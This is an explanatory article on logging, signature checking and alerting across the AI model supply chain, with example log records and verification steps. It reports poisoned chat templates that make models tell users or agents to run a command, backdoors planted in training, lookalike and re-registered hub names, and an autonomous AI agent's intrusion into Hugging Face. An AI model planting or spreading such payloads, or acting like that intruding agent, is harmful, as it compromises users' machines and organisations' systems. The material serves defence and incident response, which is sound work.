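# Logging and alerting for AI models: downloads, signature checks, loading and registry changes

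## What happens to a model between its maker and its use?

Logging and alerting for AI models is the practice of recording what happens to a model's files as an organisation downloads, checks, stores and loads them, and of warning staff when a record suggests tampering. It is part of supply-chain security, which deals with attacks on software before it reaches the machine that runs it. Most organisations that use a large model start with one that somebody else trained. They copy its files, alter them, store them and copy them again to the servers that run the model for users, and each copy gives an attacker a chance to replace or poison the files.

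An artifact is any file or set of files that makes up a model. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Other files hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), the chat template (which arranges a conversation into the single text the model receives) and sometimes program code. An attacker can change what the model does without altering the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, pairs it with altered wrapper code and metadata, and re-uploads the bundle disguised as an official release.

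A security team can search an ordinary software package for malicious code, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether the model is malicious until someone runs it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explained this in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). Defenders therefore depend on knowing where a model's files came from and whether anyone has changed them since.

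A hypothetical company downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and trains it further to answer customers' questions. The result is a 14 GB artifact, roughly the size of seven billion weights at two bytes each. The company registers it as version 7 and serves it on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work.

| Step | What the company does | What an attacker could change |
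|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | Copies the open-weight model from a public hub | The upload (a lookalike under a similar name), the reference that selects a version, or the bytes in transit |
| 2. Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on its own data | The training data, a saved state of the training run, or a converted copy made afterwards |
| 3. Signing | Signs a list of the finished files | The files and their signature together, with a stolen key or a hijacked signing job |
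| 4. Registration | Enters the result as version 7 and approves it | The approval, or the pointer to the stored files |
| 5. Delivery | Has the cluster fetch version 7 from storage | The stored bytes, or the reference that the cluster uses |
| 6. Loading | Reads the files into the server's memory | The local copy after the check, or code that runs on loading |

### Download and fine-tuning

The company starts at a model hub, a public site for downloading models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular, hosts over 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A model's name on a hub is weak evidence of its origin. Several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. One belongs to Meta, and the others, Maruseac said, belong to security researchers who want to prove that the name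 is not enough. Attackers have also used misleading names, first in ordinary software and later on hubs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification) lists a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a programming tool.

Even the right account can deliver the wrong files. Suppose the company's download script requests "main", the usual name for the current state of a repository. This name is a mutable reference, which means it can point to different bytes at different times. On Monday it points to commit a41c (a commit is one saved state of the files). On Thursday somebody with the publisher's stolen password moves it to commit e07b, and the same script downloads different weights. The exact commit the name pointed to at the moment of use is called the revision. If the company records only "main" and not the revision, nobody can later tell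 Monday's copy from Thursday's.

A digest identifies a file's exact contents. A program computes it from the file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long, even for a 14 GB file.

The company also needs a trustworthy source for the expected digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) accounts for tampering in three places before a model reaches memory: on the network, in the user's own storage and at the hub. A digest copied from the hub's page will expose a later change to the file on the company's disks, but it offers no protection against an attacker who controls the hub and can replace both the file and the digest.

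Fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data, changes the model's weights and therefore its digest, so the maker's signature no longer covers the result. A provenance attestation can link the fine-tuned model back to the maker's original. SLSA defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced, and an attestation is a signed statement of it. For version 7, the attestation might record that training job 5521 made the artifact with digest 7be1 on 3 March, from revision a41c and a dataset with digest c90d.

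Nobody can check that statement by repeating the training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, so a mismatch between digests would not show that the statement is false. The record made at the time of training is the only authoritative account of how the model was produced, but it is only as reliable as the system that issued it. An attacker who controls the training cluster can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, and the poisoned model will still carry a valid attestation.

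Insiders have done damage at this stage. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Maruseac described interns who corrupted a checkpoint (a saved state of a training run) so that a colleague's job restarted from the damaged copy.

Many models are also converted before use. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and the output is again a new file that the maker never signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment of the conversion (compiler, processor type, arithmetic settings), so an outsider could not recompute a file from the recorded information alone. But conversion is far more repeatable than training. For four of the repositories, Liu and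 Tsai supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, a detailed recipe that the publishers had left out. Seven of eight files then matched the published ones bit for bit on ordinary PC-type processors.

### Signing and registration

A signature ties a digest to a signer. The signer creates it with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Because a model consists of many files, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the signer puts the digest of every file into one list and signs the list. If an attacker edits a single line of version 7's chat template, the template's digest no longer matches the list, and if the attacker changes the list to match, the signature check fails.

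The verifier, the program that makes this comparison, also checks the signing identity, which is the person, account or automated job that the signature names as the signer. A thief who steals the company's key can sign a poisoned model, and the verifier will accept it. A hijacked build system is as bad because it can produce malicious files with genuine signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LiteLLM, a software library. In early 2026, attackers used its release pipeline to publish a version that stole passwords and keys.

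Transparency logs, which are append-only records of signatures, exist partly for this situation. They can be public or private, and anyone with access can search them. Google recommends signing models with Sigstore, a set of tools that records signatures in a public log, so that anybody can audit signatures on malicious files. If a thief signs a false version 7 in the name of the company's training job, and the verifier accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to leave an entry there. Staff who search the log for their own signing identity will find a signature that matches no job they ran. The log does not stop the theft, and it helps only if someone checks it.

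The company then enters the model in its model registry, its own catalogue of model versions. The entry for version 7 might give the status "approved", the name of the approver, the digest 7be1 and a pointer to a folder in cloud storage. The registry often holds no weights, so an attacker has two routes. They can edit the entry, by marking a rejected version as approved or moving the pointer to another folder, or they can leave the entry alone and overwrite the files in the folder. SLSA lists a precedent for the second route at Codecov, a software-testing firm, where an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in a storage bucket that customers downloaded from directly.

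The two routes leave traces in different records. Editing or approving an entry produces a control-plane event, which records a management action, while reading or overwriting the stored bytes produces a data-plane event. A company that keeps only control-plane events would see nothing unusual about version 7 if someone overwrote its weights.

### Delivery and loading

Version 7 now has to reach the machines that run it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied this step in Kubernetes, software for running clusters. Usually, a helper program downloads the model from storage whenever a new copy of the server starts. If the company adds forty copies, the cluster downloads the 14 GB model forty times, and any of those downloads can go wrong.

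Operators can refer to container images, the packages that carry the serving software, by digest and have the cluster check their signatures before anything starts. Kliukovkin found that the model, by contrast, typically arrives under a mutable reference and without a check, after the cluster's checks on what may run are complete. If someone compromises the storage bucket, re-points the revision or intercepts the model on the network, the server therefore still starts and answers users from unverified weights. Some makers sign their models, including NVIDIA, which signs each model version in its catalogue in the OpenSSF format. But recipients still had to do any checking during download manually.

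Kliukovkin proposes that the helper program compare the download with an expected digest, or require a valid signature from an approved signer. A company that adopts such a check has to choose between enforce mode, in which the system refuses to start a model that fails, and warn mode, in which it starts the model and reports the failure.

After the files pass the check, they sit on a disk that programs other than the server may be able to reach, and one of those programs could alter the weights before the server uses them. Kliukovkin adds that when only the main server program restarts, it reads the same files again without a new check.

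Loading, the last step, copies the files into memory, and with some formats it also runs code. Pickle, a common way of saving Python objects, can store instructions that run as the file opens. An attacker who gets such a file onto the server gains control of the machine before the model answers any questions. Safer formats and restricted loading modes lower this risk but do not remove it. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in security-oriented loading mechanisms, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a machine-learning framework. Each flaw let a malicious file run arbitrary code.

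### Logs and alerts

An organisation keeps logs for later reference and sends alerts when someone must act now. If a server fetches version 7 and the digest is 7be1, as expected, the event only needs to be logged. If the digest differs, the event should trigger an alert.

Hugging Face used both logging and alerting in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Automated analysis of security signals flagged the compromise. Investigators then used a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the timeline and identify the credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Afterwards the company changed its alerting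 so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Investigating a tampered model is also difficult because the hub download, the registry entry and the loading on the cluster are recorded in separate systems. Investigators need a correlation key, a value that appears in several logs and lets them join the entries. For version 7, the digest 7be1 can serve as this key if each system records it. The name "version 7" is less reliable because an attacker may have changed what it points to.

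### What eight governments recommend

Government guidance covers the checks along this path much better than the record-keeping. Australia published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025. The revised edition of March 2026, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), was published jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It tells organisations to check models with digests and digital signatures, keep a registry of specific versions they have verified, tested and approved, and prefer file formats that cannot execute code. The revision added sections on testing a model's performance and quarantining outside data before use. The agencies acknowledge that a digest or signature only shows that a file matches its source, so these checks miss changes made before publication.

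The guidance mentions logging only once, in a list of hardware and infrastructure measures that includes signed drivers and verified boot. It calls for an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, but does not specify which downloads, failed checks, registry changes or model loads to record, or how long to keep the records. A company could follow all of its advice on models, properly approve version 7 of a model, and still be unable to list the servers that loaded it.

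## What should be recorded when a model is downloaded?

A company that wants to know later which model files it downloaded must keep its own record. Hugging Face offers organisations a download report, but according to the download analytics page in its *Hub documentation*, the report gives only each member's total bytes downloaded and the date of their last download. It does not list repositories, revisions or files. The company's own record, the download event, should link a person or an automated job to the exact bytes that arrived.

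### From a name to a set of files

Suppose the example company's training script requests the "main" version of "examplelab/base-7b". This invented name follows Hugging Face's format, with the publisher's account first and the model second.

The hub first looks up the model's name. If the publisher has transferred the model to another account, the hub returns a redirect (status code 307), which the client (the program downloading the model) follows automatically. If the publisher has deleted its account without transferring the model, the hub returns an error (status code 404). The company should record the name it requested, the final name after any redirect, and any failed requests. Hubs also routinely redirect clients to separate storage servers for large files.

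Next, the client turns "main" into a revision. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the client writes the current commit to a small text file named "main" in the folder where it keeps earlier downloads, and overwrites that file the next time somebody downloads by that name. After Thursday's download in the example, the file contains only e07b, not Monday's a41c. The script can easily record the revision during the download, however. The client gives it a local path for each file, and in an example from Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, that path includes the full commit hash, which the script can copy into the log.

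The client then fetches only the files it does not already have. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the README changes between two revisions while the 321 MB weights file stays the same, so the cache stores the weights once and both revisions point to that copy. The download event should therefore list every file in the revision, including those the client did not fetch. If an attacker changed only the chat template of the example model, the next download might transfer a few kilobytes, and a log of transferred files would omit the 14 GB of weights that the job also used.

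Finally, the company needs a SHA-256 digest of each file, which the script should compute from the bytes on disk. At 500 MB per second, this takes 28 seconds for 14 GB. The cache already uses digests as file names, but these come from the hub and may not match the files on disk. The cache also uses SHA-256 only for large files. Small files, which often include the configuration and the chat template, get names based on SHA-1, an older method for which researchers have produced different files with the same digest.

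### The download event

| Field | What staff can find out from it later |
|---|---|
| Requester and credential | Who asked for the model, and which access token to replace after a leak |
| Job and machine | Which training run or server received the files |
| Source | Which hub, catalogue or internal mirror supplied the bytes |
| Publisher and final name | Whose account the files came from, after any redirect |
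| Requested reference | Whether the script asked for a fixed revision or for a name that can move |
| Resolved revision | Which saved state of the repository the job received |
| Digest of each file | Whether the company holds a particular file, whatever its name |
| Size of each file, and bytes transferred | Whether a file is complete, and how much of the model was already on disk |
| Start and end time | Whether the download fell within a period when the hub or publisher was compromised |
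| Cache result | Whether the files came from the hub that day or from an older copy |
| Outcome | Whether the request succeeded, and the status code if it failed |

For Monday's download, the event might look like this, with the digests shortened to four characters:

```
event              model_download
started            2026-03-02 09:14:07 UTC
finished           2026-03-02 09:31:52 UTC
requester          svc-training (service account)
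credential         token ID t-19
job                5521
machine            gpu-node-12
source             public hub
publisher          examplelab
requested name     examplelab/base-7b
final name         examplelab/base-7b (no redirect)
reference          main
revision           a41c
cache result       miss
transferred        14.0 GB
outcome            success (200)

files
  weights-1.safetensors     9.9 GB    3f0a
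  weights-2.safetensors     4.1 GB    91dc
  config.json               0.7 KB    5be2
  tokenizer.json            9.1 MB    c3d7
  chat_template.jinja       3.2 KB    08af
digest of file list                   b82f
```

The last line is a digest of the sorted list of file names and file digests, so other logs can refer to a model made of many files by a single value. Thursday's event would have the same requested name and reference, but the revision, the digests for the weights and the digest for the list would be different. The credential field holds an identifier for the access token, never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use a token recorded there.

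The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why a download event should record the time and the credential. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company urged users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. A customer with complete download events could list the tokens its jobs used. If Hugging Face had found altered models, the customer could also have listed its downloads from the affected days and compared their digests with those of clean copies.

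### When a publisher's name changes hands

A record that contains the publisher's name can still mislead, because the name may later belong to somebody else. Itay Saraf and Ofir Balassiano of Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload a model under the old path (*Model Namespace Reuse*, 2025). They tested this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, and found that several of the Hugging Face models it offered for direct deployment came from publishers that no longer existed.

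The researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names that could be re-registered. The attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their backdoors afterwards. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

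Users are less likely to notice the attack if the publisher transferred its models before deleting the account. Suppose examplelab moves its model to "newlab/base-7b" and closes its old account. The hub redirects requests for the old name, so the example company's script keeps working. If an attacker then registers "examplelab" and uploads a model called "base-7b", the redirect stops and the script downloads the attacker's files, again without an error.

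A log of only the requested names would show nothing but successful downloads of "examplelab/base-7b". If the log also included the final name and the status code, it would show several months of redirects to newlab, then a download directly from examplelab at an unfamiliar revision. If the publisher had deleted its model without transferring it, the log would show a run of 404 errors and then a success, which is one reason to record failures. If the hub publishes a repository's creation date, the event should include it, because the attacker's repository would be newer than the original.

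Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a fixed revision instead of the latest one. If the script requests a41c, the download from the attacker's repository will succeed only if that repository contains the commit, and therefore the original files. They also recommend copying important models to storage that the company controls, after scanning and verifying them.

The event's source field should name both the catalogue that supplied the model and the original publisher. Vertex AI and Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, both offered Hugging Face models with reusable names through their own catalogues, so someone who downloaded one would have dealt only with Google. If the catalogue does not list the original revision, the file digests are the best remaining way to connect the copy to its source.

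### The fake Privacy Filter

Attackers can also register a new account that looks plausible. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) gives the genuine repository as "openai/privacy-filter" and the fake as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". A company that logged only the part after the slash could not have told from its logs which one it had downloaded.

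The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May. Its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the description page was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, except for instructions to run a file called start.bat or loader.py. On Windows, the loader fetched and ran a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

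The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Download counts are also easy to inflate because, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, the hub counts every request for certain files, including HEAD requests, which fetch information about a file but not its contents. The number of real victims is therefore unknown, and a company could not tell from the download count whether its own staff were among them.

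The fake also shows why a download event should cover more than the weights. HiddenLayer published SHA-256 digests for start.bat and loader.py, but a company could match those digests only if it had recorded digests for scripts. HiddenLayer also found six more malicious repositories under an account called "anthfu", with names such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro". Their loader did nearly the same thing but had a different digest, so a search for the first loader's digest alone would have missed all six.

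Even a complete download event would have left out part of this attack. The loader took its instructions from a public web page that the attackers could edit at any time without changing the repository. The digest of loader.py identifies the script that a company downloaded, but not the program that the script fetched when somebody ran it. Investigators would need the machine's network records to trace that program.

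### A payload that arrived before its trigger

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The article acknowledges that the "victims" in its title are downloads, so fewer people may have been affected. The scan looked for poisoned chat templates and hidden data in model files, so the count doesn't cover other kinds of malicious model.

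All five models used GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the chat template and other metadata into one file. An account called Mir2k had published two of them. Each contained a Windows program after the end of the model data, where the software that runs GGUF models never reads. The program gave an attacker remote control of the computer, but only after someone extracted and started it. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would do both if a user pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line.

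The hidden program was uploaded before the malicious templates. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the model uploads to 22 and 24 November, when the templates were still clean. The malicious templates followed on 26 November, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Mir2k replaced both templates twice that day. Each model therefore had three versions under the same name. All three contained the hidden program, but only the later two prompted the user to run it.

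A company that downloaded one of these models on 25 November and again on 27 November, and logged only the name, would have two identical entries for files that behave differently. By 29 November it could no longer inspect the repository, because Hugging Face had disabled all five. If each entry had included the revision and digest, the company could have established which version each machine received. A date would not have been enough to identify the version downloaded on 26 November, because the template changed twice that day.

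Pinning downloads to a fixed revision would have given only partial protection. A company that kept using the first version would never have received the malicious template, but the hidden program would have stayed on its disks, in a file whose digest matched at every check.

File size is another clue in this case. A GGUF file's header and table of contents determine where the model data ends, so software can compare that point with the recorded size. In one of the Mir2k models, the uncompressed program and the filler after it came to about 12 MB. The comparison would have exposed those extra bytes, though antivirus programs raised no alert.

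The other three models came from an account called timdedid, and their templates targeted AI agents that can run commands. According to ThreatRoundup, the three files were identical byte for byte despite their different names. On 29 November, KIberblick found a file with the same SHA-256 digest under a fourth name on Ollama, another site for sharing models. It was still available and had been downloaded 173 times. To find every copy in its records, the company would need to search for all four names or just the one digest.

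### Caches and proxies as log sources

The training script is the best place to create the download event because it can record the job and the requester. But people also download models without the script. For example, the instructions for the fake Privacy Filter were to clone its repository (copy it with the version-control program Git). If an employee had done this, a log written only by the company's training script would have missed the download.

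The cache on each machine can fill some of the gaps. It has a separate folder for every revision downloaded through the client, and the entries inside are usually links to files named by their digests. In the example, an investigator who found folders for both a41c and e07b could conclude that both revisions reached the machine. The cache does not record the job or the person, so the folders alone would not connect either revision to a training run. Users can also delete the cache or move it with a setting. On Windows machines that do not support these links, the cache stores ordinary copies without digests in their names, and an investigator has to compute the digests.

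A proxy is a server through which the company's machines reach the internet. If the firewall blocks every other route, the proxy's log will include downloads by script, Git and browser. Because the connection to the hub is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can record the hub's address, the time and the amount of data, but not the model's name. To record more, the company can decrypt the traffic at the proxy or run an internal mirror, a server that fetches models from the hub and passes them on. Staff and jobs request models from the mirror by name, and the mirror can log each file.

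A mirror adds a second download time. Suppose it fetched a41c on Monday and caches each response for a week. A job that requests "main" on Thursday will still receive a41c, although "main" on the hub now points to e07b. The mirror's log should record when it fetched the files from the hub, and the job's event should record when it received them and that they came from a stored copy. Without both times, an investigator might look up what "main" pointed to on the hub on Thursday and wrongly conclude that the job had received the attacker's weights.

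A mirror or local cache can also continue to supply a malicious model after a hub removes it, and those requests may never reach the hub. KIberblick therefore advises companies to search their servers, model caches and internal registries for the five Malspark models. Cloud storage services often don't log who reads files by default, so a mirror that keeps its files in one may need extra configuration.

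## How is a model's signature checked, and what do the failures mean?

A download event records which bytes arrived, but not whether they match what the maker released. To check, the company runs a verifier, which compares the files with a signature that the maker published beside them. If the comparison fails, the verifier may print only one line, leaving staff to work out whether somebody tampered with the model or a download stopped early.

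IBM and NVIDIA sign models in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The reference program for signing and checking, documented in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is still labeled "alpha", and IBM describes its signing of Granite models as experimental.

### The signature file, from the inside out

An OMS signature is a separate file, often named model.sig, that sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. Its innermost layer is the list of file digests, known as the manifest. For version 7 of the example model, the manifest might look like this:

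```
weights-1.safetensors     2ab6
weights-2.safetensors     e10d
config.json               5be2
tokenizer.json            c3d7
chat_template.jinja       1c7e
```

The configuration and the tokenizer have the same digests as in the downloaded base model because fine-tuning didn't change them. The weights are new, and so is the chat template, which the company rewrote for its customers. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also suggests a digest of the whole list, like the one in the download event. For version 7, that digest is 7be1.

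Signing a single list of digests protects the combination of files as well as each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a maker signs every file separately, users can mix signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could pair the weights of version 7 with the chat template of version 4, and both signatures would be valid. Because the list has a separate digest for each file, a user who needs only one of several weight formats can check those files alone.

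The next layer is a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for claims about software. It contains the manifest and names the type of claim. A signature file can currently hold only one claim, so a model that somebody has fine-tuned, tested and quantized may need a separate file for each claim. Maruseac told OpenSSF that version 2 of the format will combine them. An early proposal gave each claim its own line in a shared file, but he acknowledged that somebody could delete a line.

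An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The signature covers only the statement, a short text that contains digests of the 14 GB of weights, and protects the weights through those digests.

The outermost layer, the bundle, adds what the verifier needs to check the signature. If the company signed with an ordinary key, the bundle holds the matching public key. If it used a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for key owners, the bundle holds a chain of certificates. If it used Sigstore's "keyless" method, the bundle holds a short-lived certificate and an entry from a transparency log.

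In the keyless method that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the training job first proves its identity to a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that names the job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the statement, and the log records the signature and the certificate. Nobody has to guard a permanent key. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows when the job signed.

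The bundle also includes a proof that the entry is in the log. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single digest covers every entry (a Merkle tree). The proof lists the neighbouring digests that a verifier needs to repeat this calculation for one entry, about 20 in a log of a million entries.

### The order of the checks

Verifying a signature requires knowing in advance whose signature to expect. For a keyless signature, this means an identity and the provider that confirms it. A Google Cloud job's identity is the name of its service account, while a GitHub job's is the address of its workflow file, including the branch. Sigstore's program has no default for either value, so the company must supply both.

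A full check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier opens the signature file and reads the bundle.
2. It checks that the certificate leads back to an authority in its trust root, the set of public keys that it trusts from the start.
3. For a keyless signature, it checks the proof from the transparency log.
4. It compares the signer named in the certificate with the expected signer.
5. It checks the signature on the statement.
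6. It computes the digest of every file on disk and compares the results with the manifest.
7. It applies the company's other rules, such as a required model name or a ban on pickle files.

Programs differ in the order of the early steps, but CoSAI puts the check of the signer's identity before the check of the files, and Sigstore also checks the files after the signature. This order avoids reading 14 GB of weights when an earlier check has already failed.

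Step 4, the comparison with the expected signer, matters because anyone with a Google account can get a genuine certificate from Sigstore. If an attacker poisons version 7 and signs the result under a private account, only this step exposes the fraud. The certificate is valid, the log contains the entry, the signature matches the statement and the files match the manifest.

If the company signs with a permanent certificate authority, the trust root needs similar care. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate. A company can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and recording its digest with every later check. NVIDIA also advises users to compare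 the verifier's installation package with an expected digest, since a fake verifier could accept anything.

### What a failure can mean

Nearly every failure has an ordinary explanation as well as a hostile one.

| Failure | Likely innocent cause | Likely hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature | The maker never signed the model, or a copying script left out model.sig | An attacker deleted the signature so that a lenient system would skip the check |
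| Untrusted certificate | The company changed its certificate authority and did not update the verifier | An attacker signed with a certificate from an authority of their own |
| Missing log proof | The maker signed with an ordinary key, which creates no log entry | A thief signed with a stolen key and avoided leaving a public trace |
| Wrong signing identity | The signing job moved to another branch, or an employee signed by hand | Somebody outside the company signed a poisoned copy |
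| Changed bytes | The download stopped early, or somebody edited or converted a file after signing | An attacker replaced the weights or the chat template |
| Extra or missing file | A tool left a temporary file in the folder, or a copying script skipped one | An attacker added a script, or removed a file to force a default setting |
| Unreachable trust root | The network failed, or the cluster has no internet access | An attacker blocked the connection to prevent the check |
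| Crashed verifier | The program ran out of memory or could not read an old signature format | An attacker supplied a malformed file that makes the program crash |

The verifier's message may not show which kind of failure occurred. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user signs a Granite model, deletes config.json and runs the check again. The program prints "Signature mismatch", although the only fault is the missing file. Someone who sees only that message in a log can't tell a lost configuration file from replaced weights. To tell them apart, the company needs the list of differences between the manifest and the files on disk.

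A file's size can explain some failed checks. IBM warns users to fetch the weights through Git LFS, an extension that stores large files outside a Git repository and leaves small text files in their place. Without it, the verifier checks a text file of about 130 bytes instead of the several gigabytes of weights listed in the manifest. The digest doesn't match, and the file's size shows that the weights were never downloaded.

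An old signature may fail even though nobody has changed the model. Some early adopters signed models in test formats, and Maruseac said that the first official release in April 2025 caused compatibility problems for them. Capitalization can also cause a failure. IBM's instructions give the Granite signing address once in lower case and once with capitals, and a verifier that compares exact text would accept only one of them.

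Even small extra files deserve attention, because some loading programs run code they find in a model's folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, says strict verification should fail if somebody adds an unsigned file. An option turns this protection off. Verifiers can also skip chosen paths, and IBM's instructions tell users to skip Git's own folder and settings file. Those exceptions are reasonable, but the check misses anything an attacker places in a skipped path. The log should therefore include the skipped paths and the setting for unsigned files.

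### What to record for each check

SLSA's *Dependency provenance* defines a type of attestation for when an organisation accepts outside software. The attestation records the software's identity, the platform that admitted it, the results of checks on its integrity and its publisher's signature, and the result of any policy check. A verification event for models needs the same information, plus enough detail to explain a failure.

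Suppose somebody edits the chat template of version 7 in storage. The next server to fetch the model might produce this event:

```
event                  model_verification
time                   2026-03-09 07:02:31 UTC
model                  support-model, version 7
requester              pod serve-7f2c on gpu-node-31
verifier               model-signing 1.1.1, package digest 60fa
policy                 serving-models, revision 12
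mode                   enforce
signature file         present, digest 44d0
signing time           2026-03-03 16:20:08 UTC
signature algorithm    ECDSA P-256
digest algorithm       SHA-256
signer expected        release-job@examplecorp
signer observed        release-job@examplecorp
certificate            trusted
log proof              valid
model digest expected  7be1
model digest observed  d93a
skipped paths          .git
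unsigned files         not allowed
result                 failed (changed bytes)
action                 refused to start

differences
  chat_template.jinja  expected 1c7e, 3.4 KB
                       observed e402, 3.9 KB
```

With both digests on record, staff can see that the weights are intact and that only the template changed. They can also search the other logs for e402 to find out who wrote that file and whether another server received it. If the event contained only "failed", staff would have to recover the altered file before they could run this search, and a repair script might already have overwritten it.

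The policy needs a revision number because the company's trust in a signer can change. CoSAI recommends that consumers reduce their trust in a signer who turns out to have made a false claim. If the company stops trusting an outside publisher, it will want to list every model that it accepted under earlier revisions because of that publisher's signature. If somebody finds a flaw in the verifier, the company can use the verifier's version to find the models that the flawed version checked. For both searches, the company must record successful checks as well as failures.

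Each verdict should have at least three possible values: passed, failed and not performed. A missing log proof means little if the policy never required one, but investigators can't tell from a blank field whether the check was performed. A verifier that crashes can't log the crash itself, so the program that started it should record the crash, the exit code and the last step completed.

Sigstore's program has several logging levels and can send traces of signing operations to monitoring systems. Its documentation doesn't define a verification event with the fields above, so the company will probably have to add one to the script that runs the check.

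### An old version with a valid signature

A signature shows who approved a set of files, but not whether they still approve of it. Kliukovkin describes how this lets an attacker who controls the storage replace the current model with an older or entirely different one from the same signer.

Suppose the company withdrew version 5 because a certain phrase made it reveal customers' data. An attacker copies the version 5 files, with their original signature, into the folder for version 7. The certificate and log entry are genuine, the expected job signed the statement, and every file matches the manifest because the manifest is also from version 5. The verifier accepts the model, and a log that records only the signer and the verdict shows a success.

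The transparency log shows nothing unusual either, because the company signed version 5 itself and the attacker created no new signature. But two fields in the event would reveal the swap. The observed digest would be version 5's instead of 7be1, and the signing time would be weeks before the training job that produced version 7.

To stop the attack rather than discover it later, the verifier must check that the model is the expected one, as well as check who signed it. Kliukovkin proposes two ways to do this. The policy can require a particular model name and, where the statement includes one, a version. Alternatively, the company can write the expected digest into the serving system's configuration, which is called digest pinning. If the configuration specifies 7be1, version 5 fails no matter who signed it.

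Pinning depends on a secure configuration, because an attacker who can edit the configuration can also change the expected digest. The company must also update the digest with every release. Kliukovkin lists two problems as still open: how a verifier should judge whether a signed model is recent enough, and how to pin models that a server requests from a hub by a changeable name.

### Where the check has to run

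CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature immediately after download and again just before loading. A hub can also check signatures. According to Maruseac, Kaggle's upload program signs a model as the user uploads it, and Kaggle's servers then verify the signature. This protects the hub against damaged or falsified uploads, but it doesn't protect a user whose copy changes afterwards. An attacker who controlled the hub could also control the "verified" mark on its pages.

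Inside a cluster, the right place to check a signature depends on how the model arrives. Kliukovkin studied this for KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. Before Kubernetes starts a pod, which is a group of containers, it can run an admission check that inspects the request and may reject it. This check can cover two of KServe's four ways of delivering a model.

| Delivery path | Which program fetches the model | Can an admission check cover it? |
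|---|---|---|
| A container image that runs beside the server and shares its files | The container runtime | Yes |
| A container image that Kubernetes attaches as a read-only disk | Kubernetes itself | Yes |
| A container image that KServe's download helper unpacks | KServe's download helper | No |
| Ordinary files in cloud storage or on a hub | KServe's download helper | No |

On the first two paths, the request names an image and can identify it by digest. The admission check approves that digest, and Kubernetes or its runtime then fetches the matching bytes. Current checking tools still need special configuration to find the reference when the image arrives as a disk, but Kliukovkin considers this a gap in configuration rather than design.

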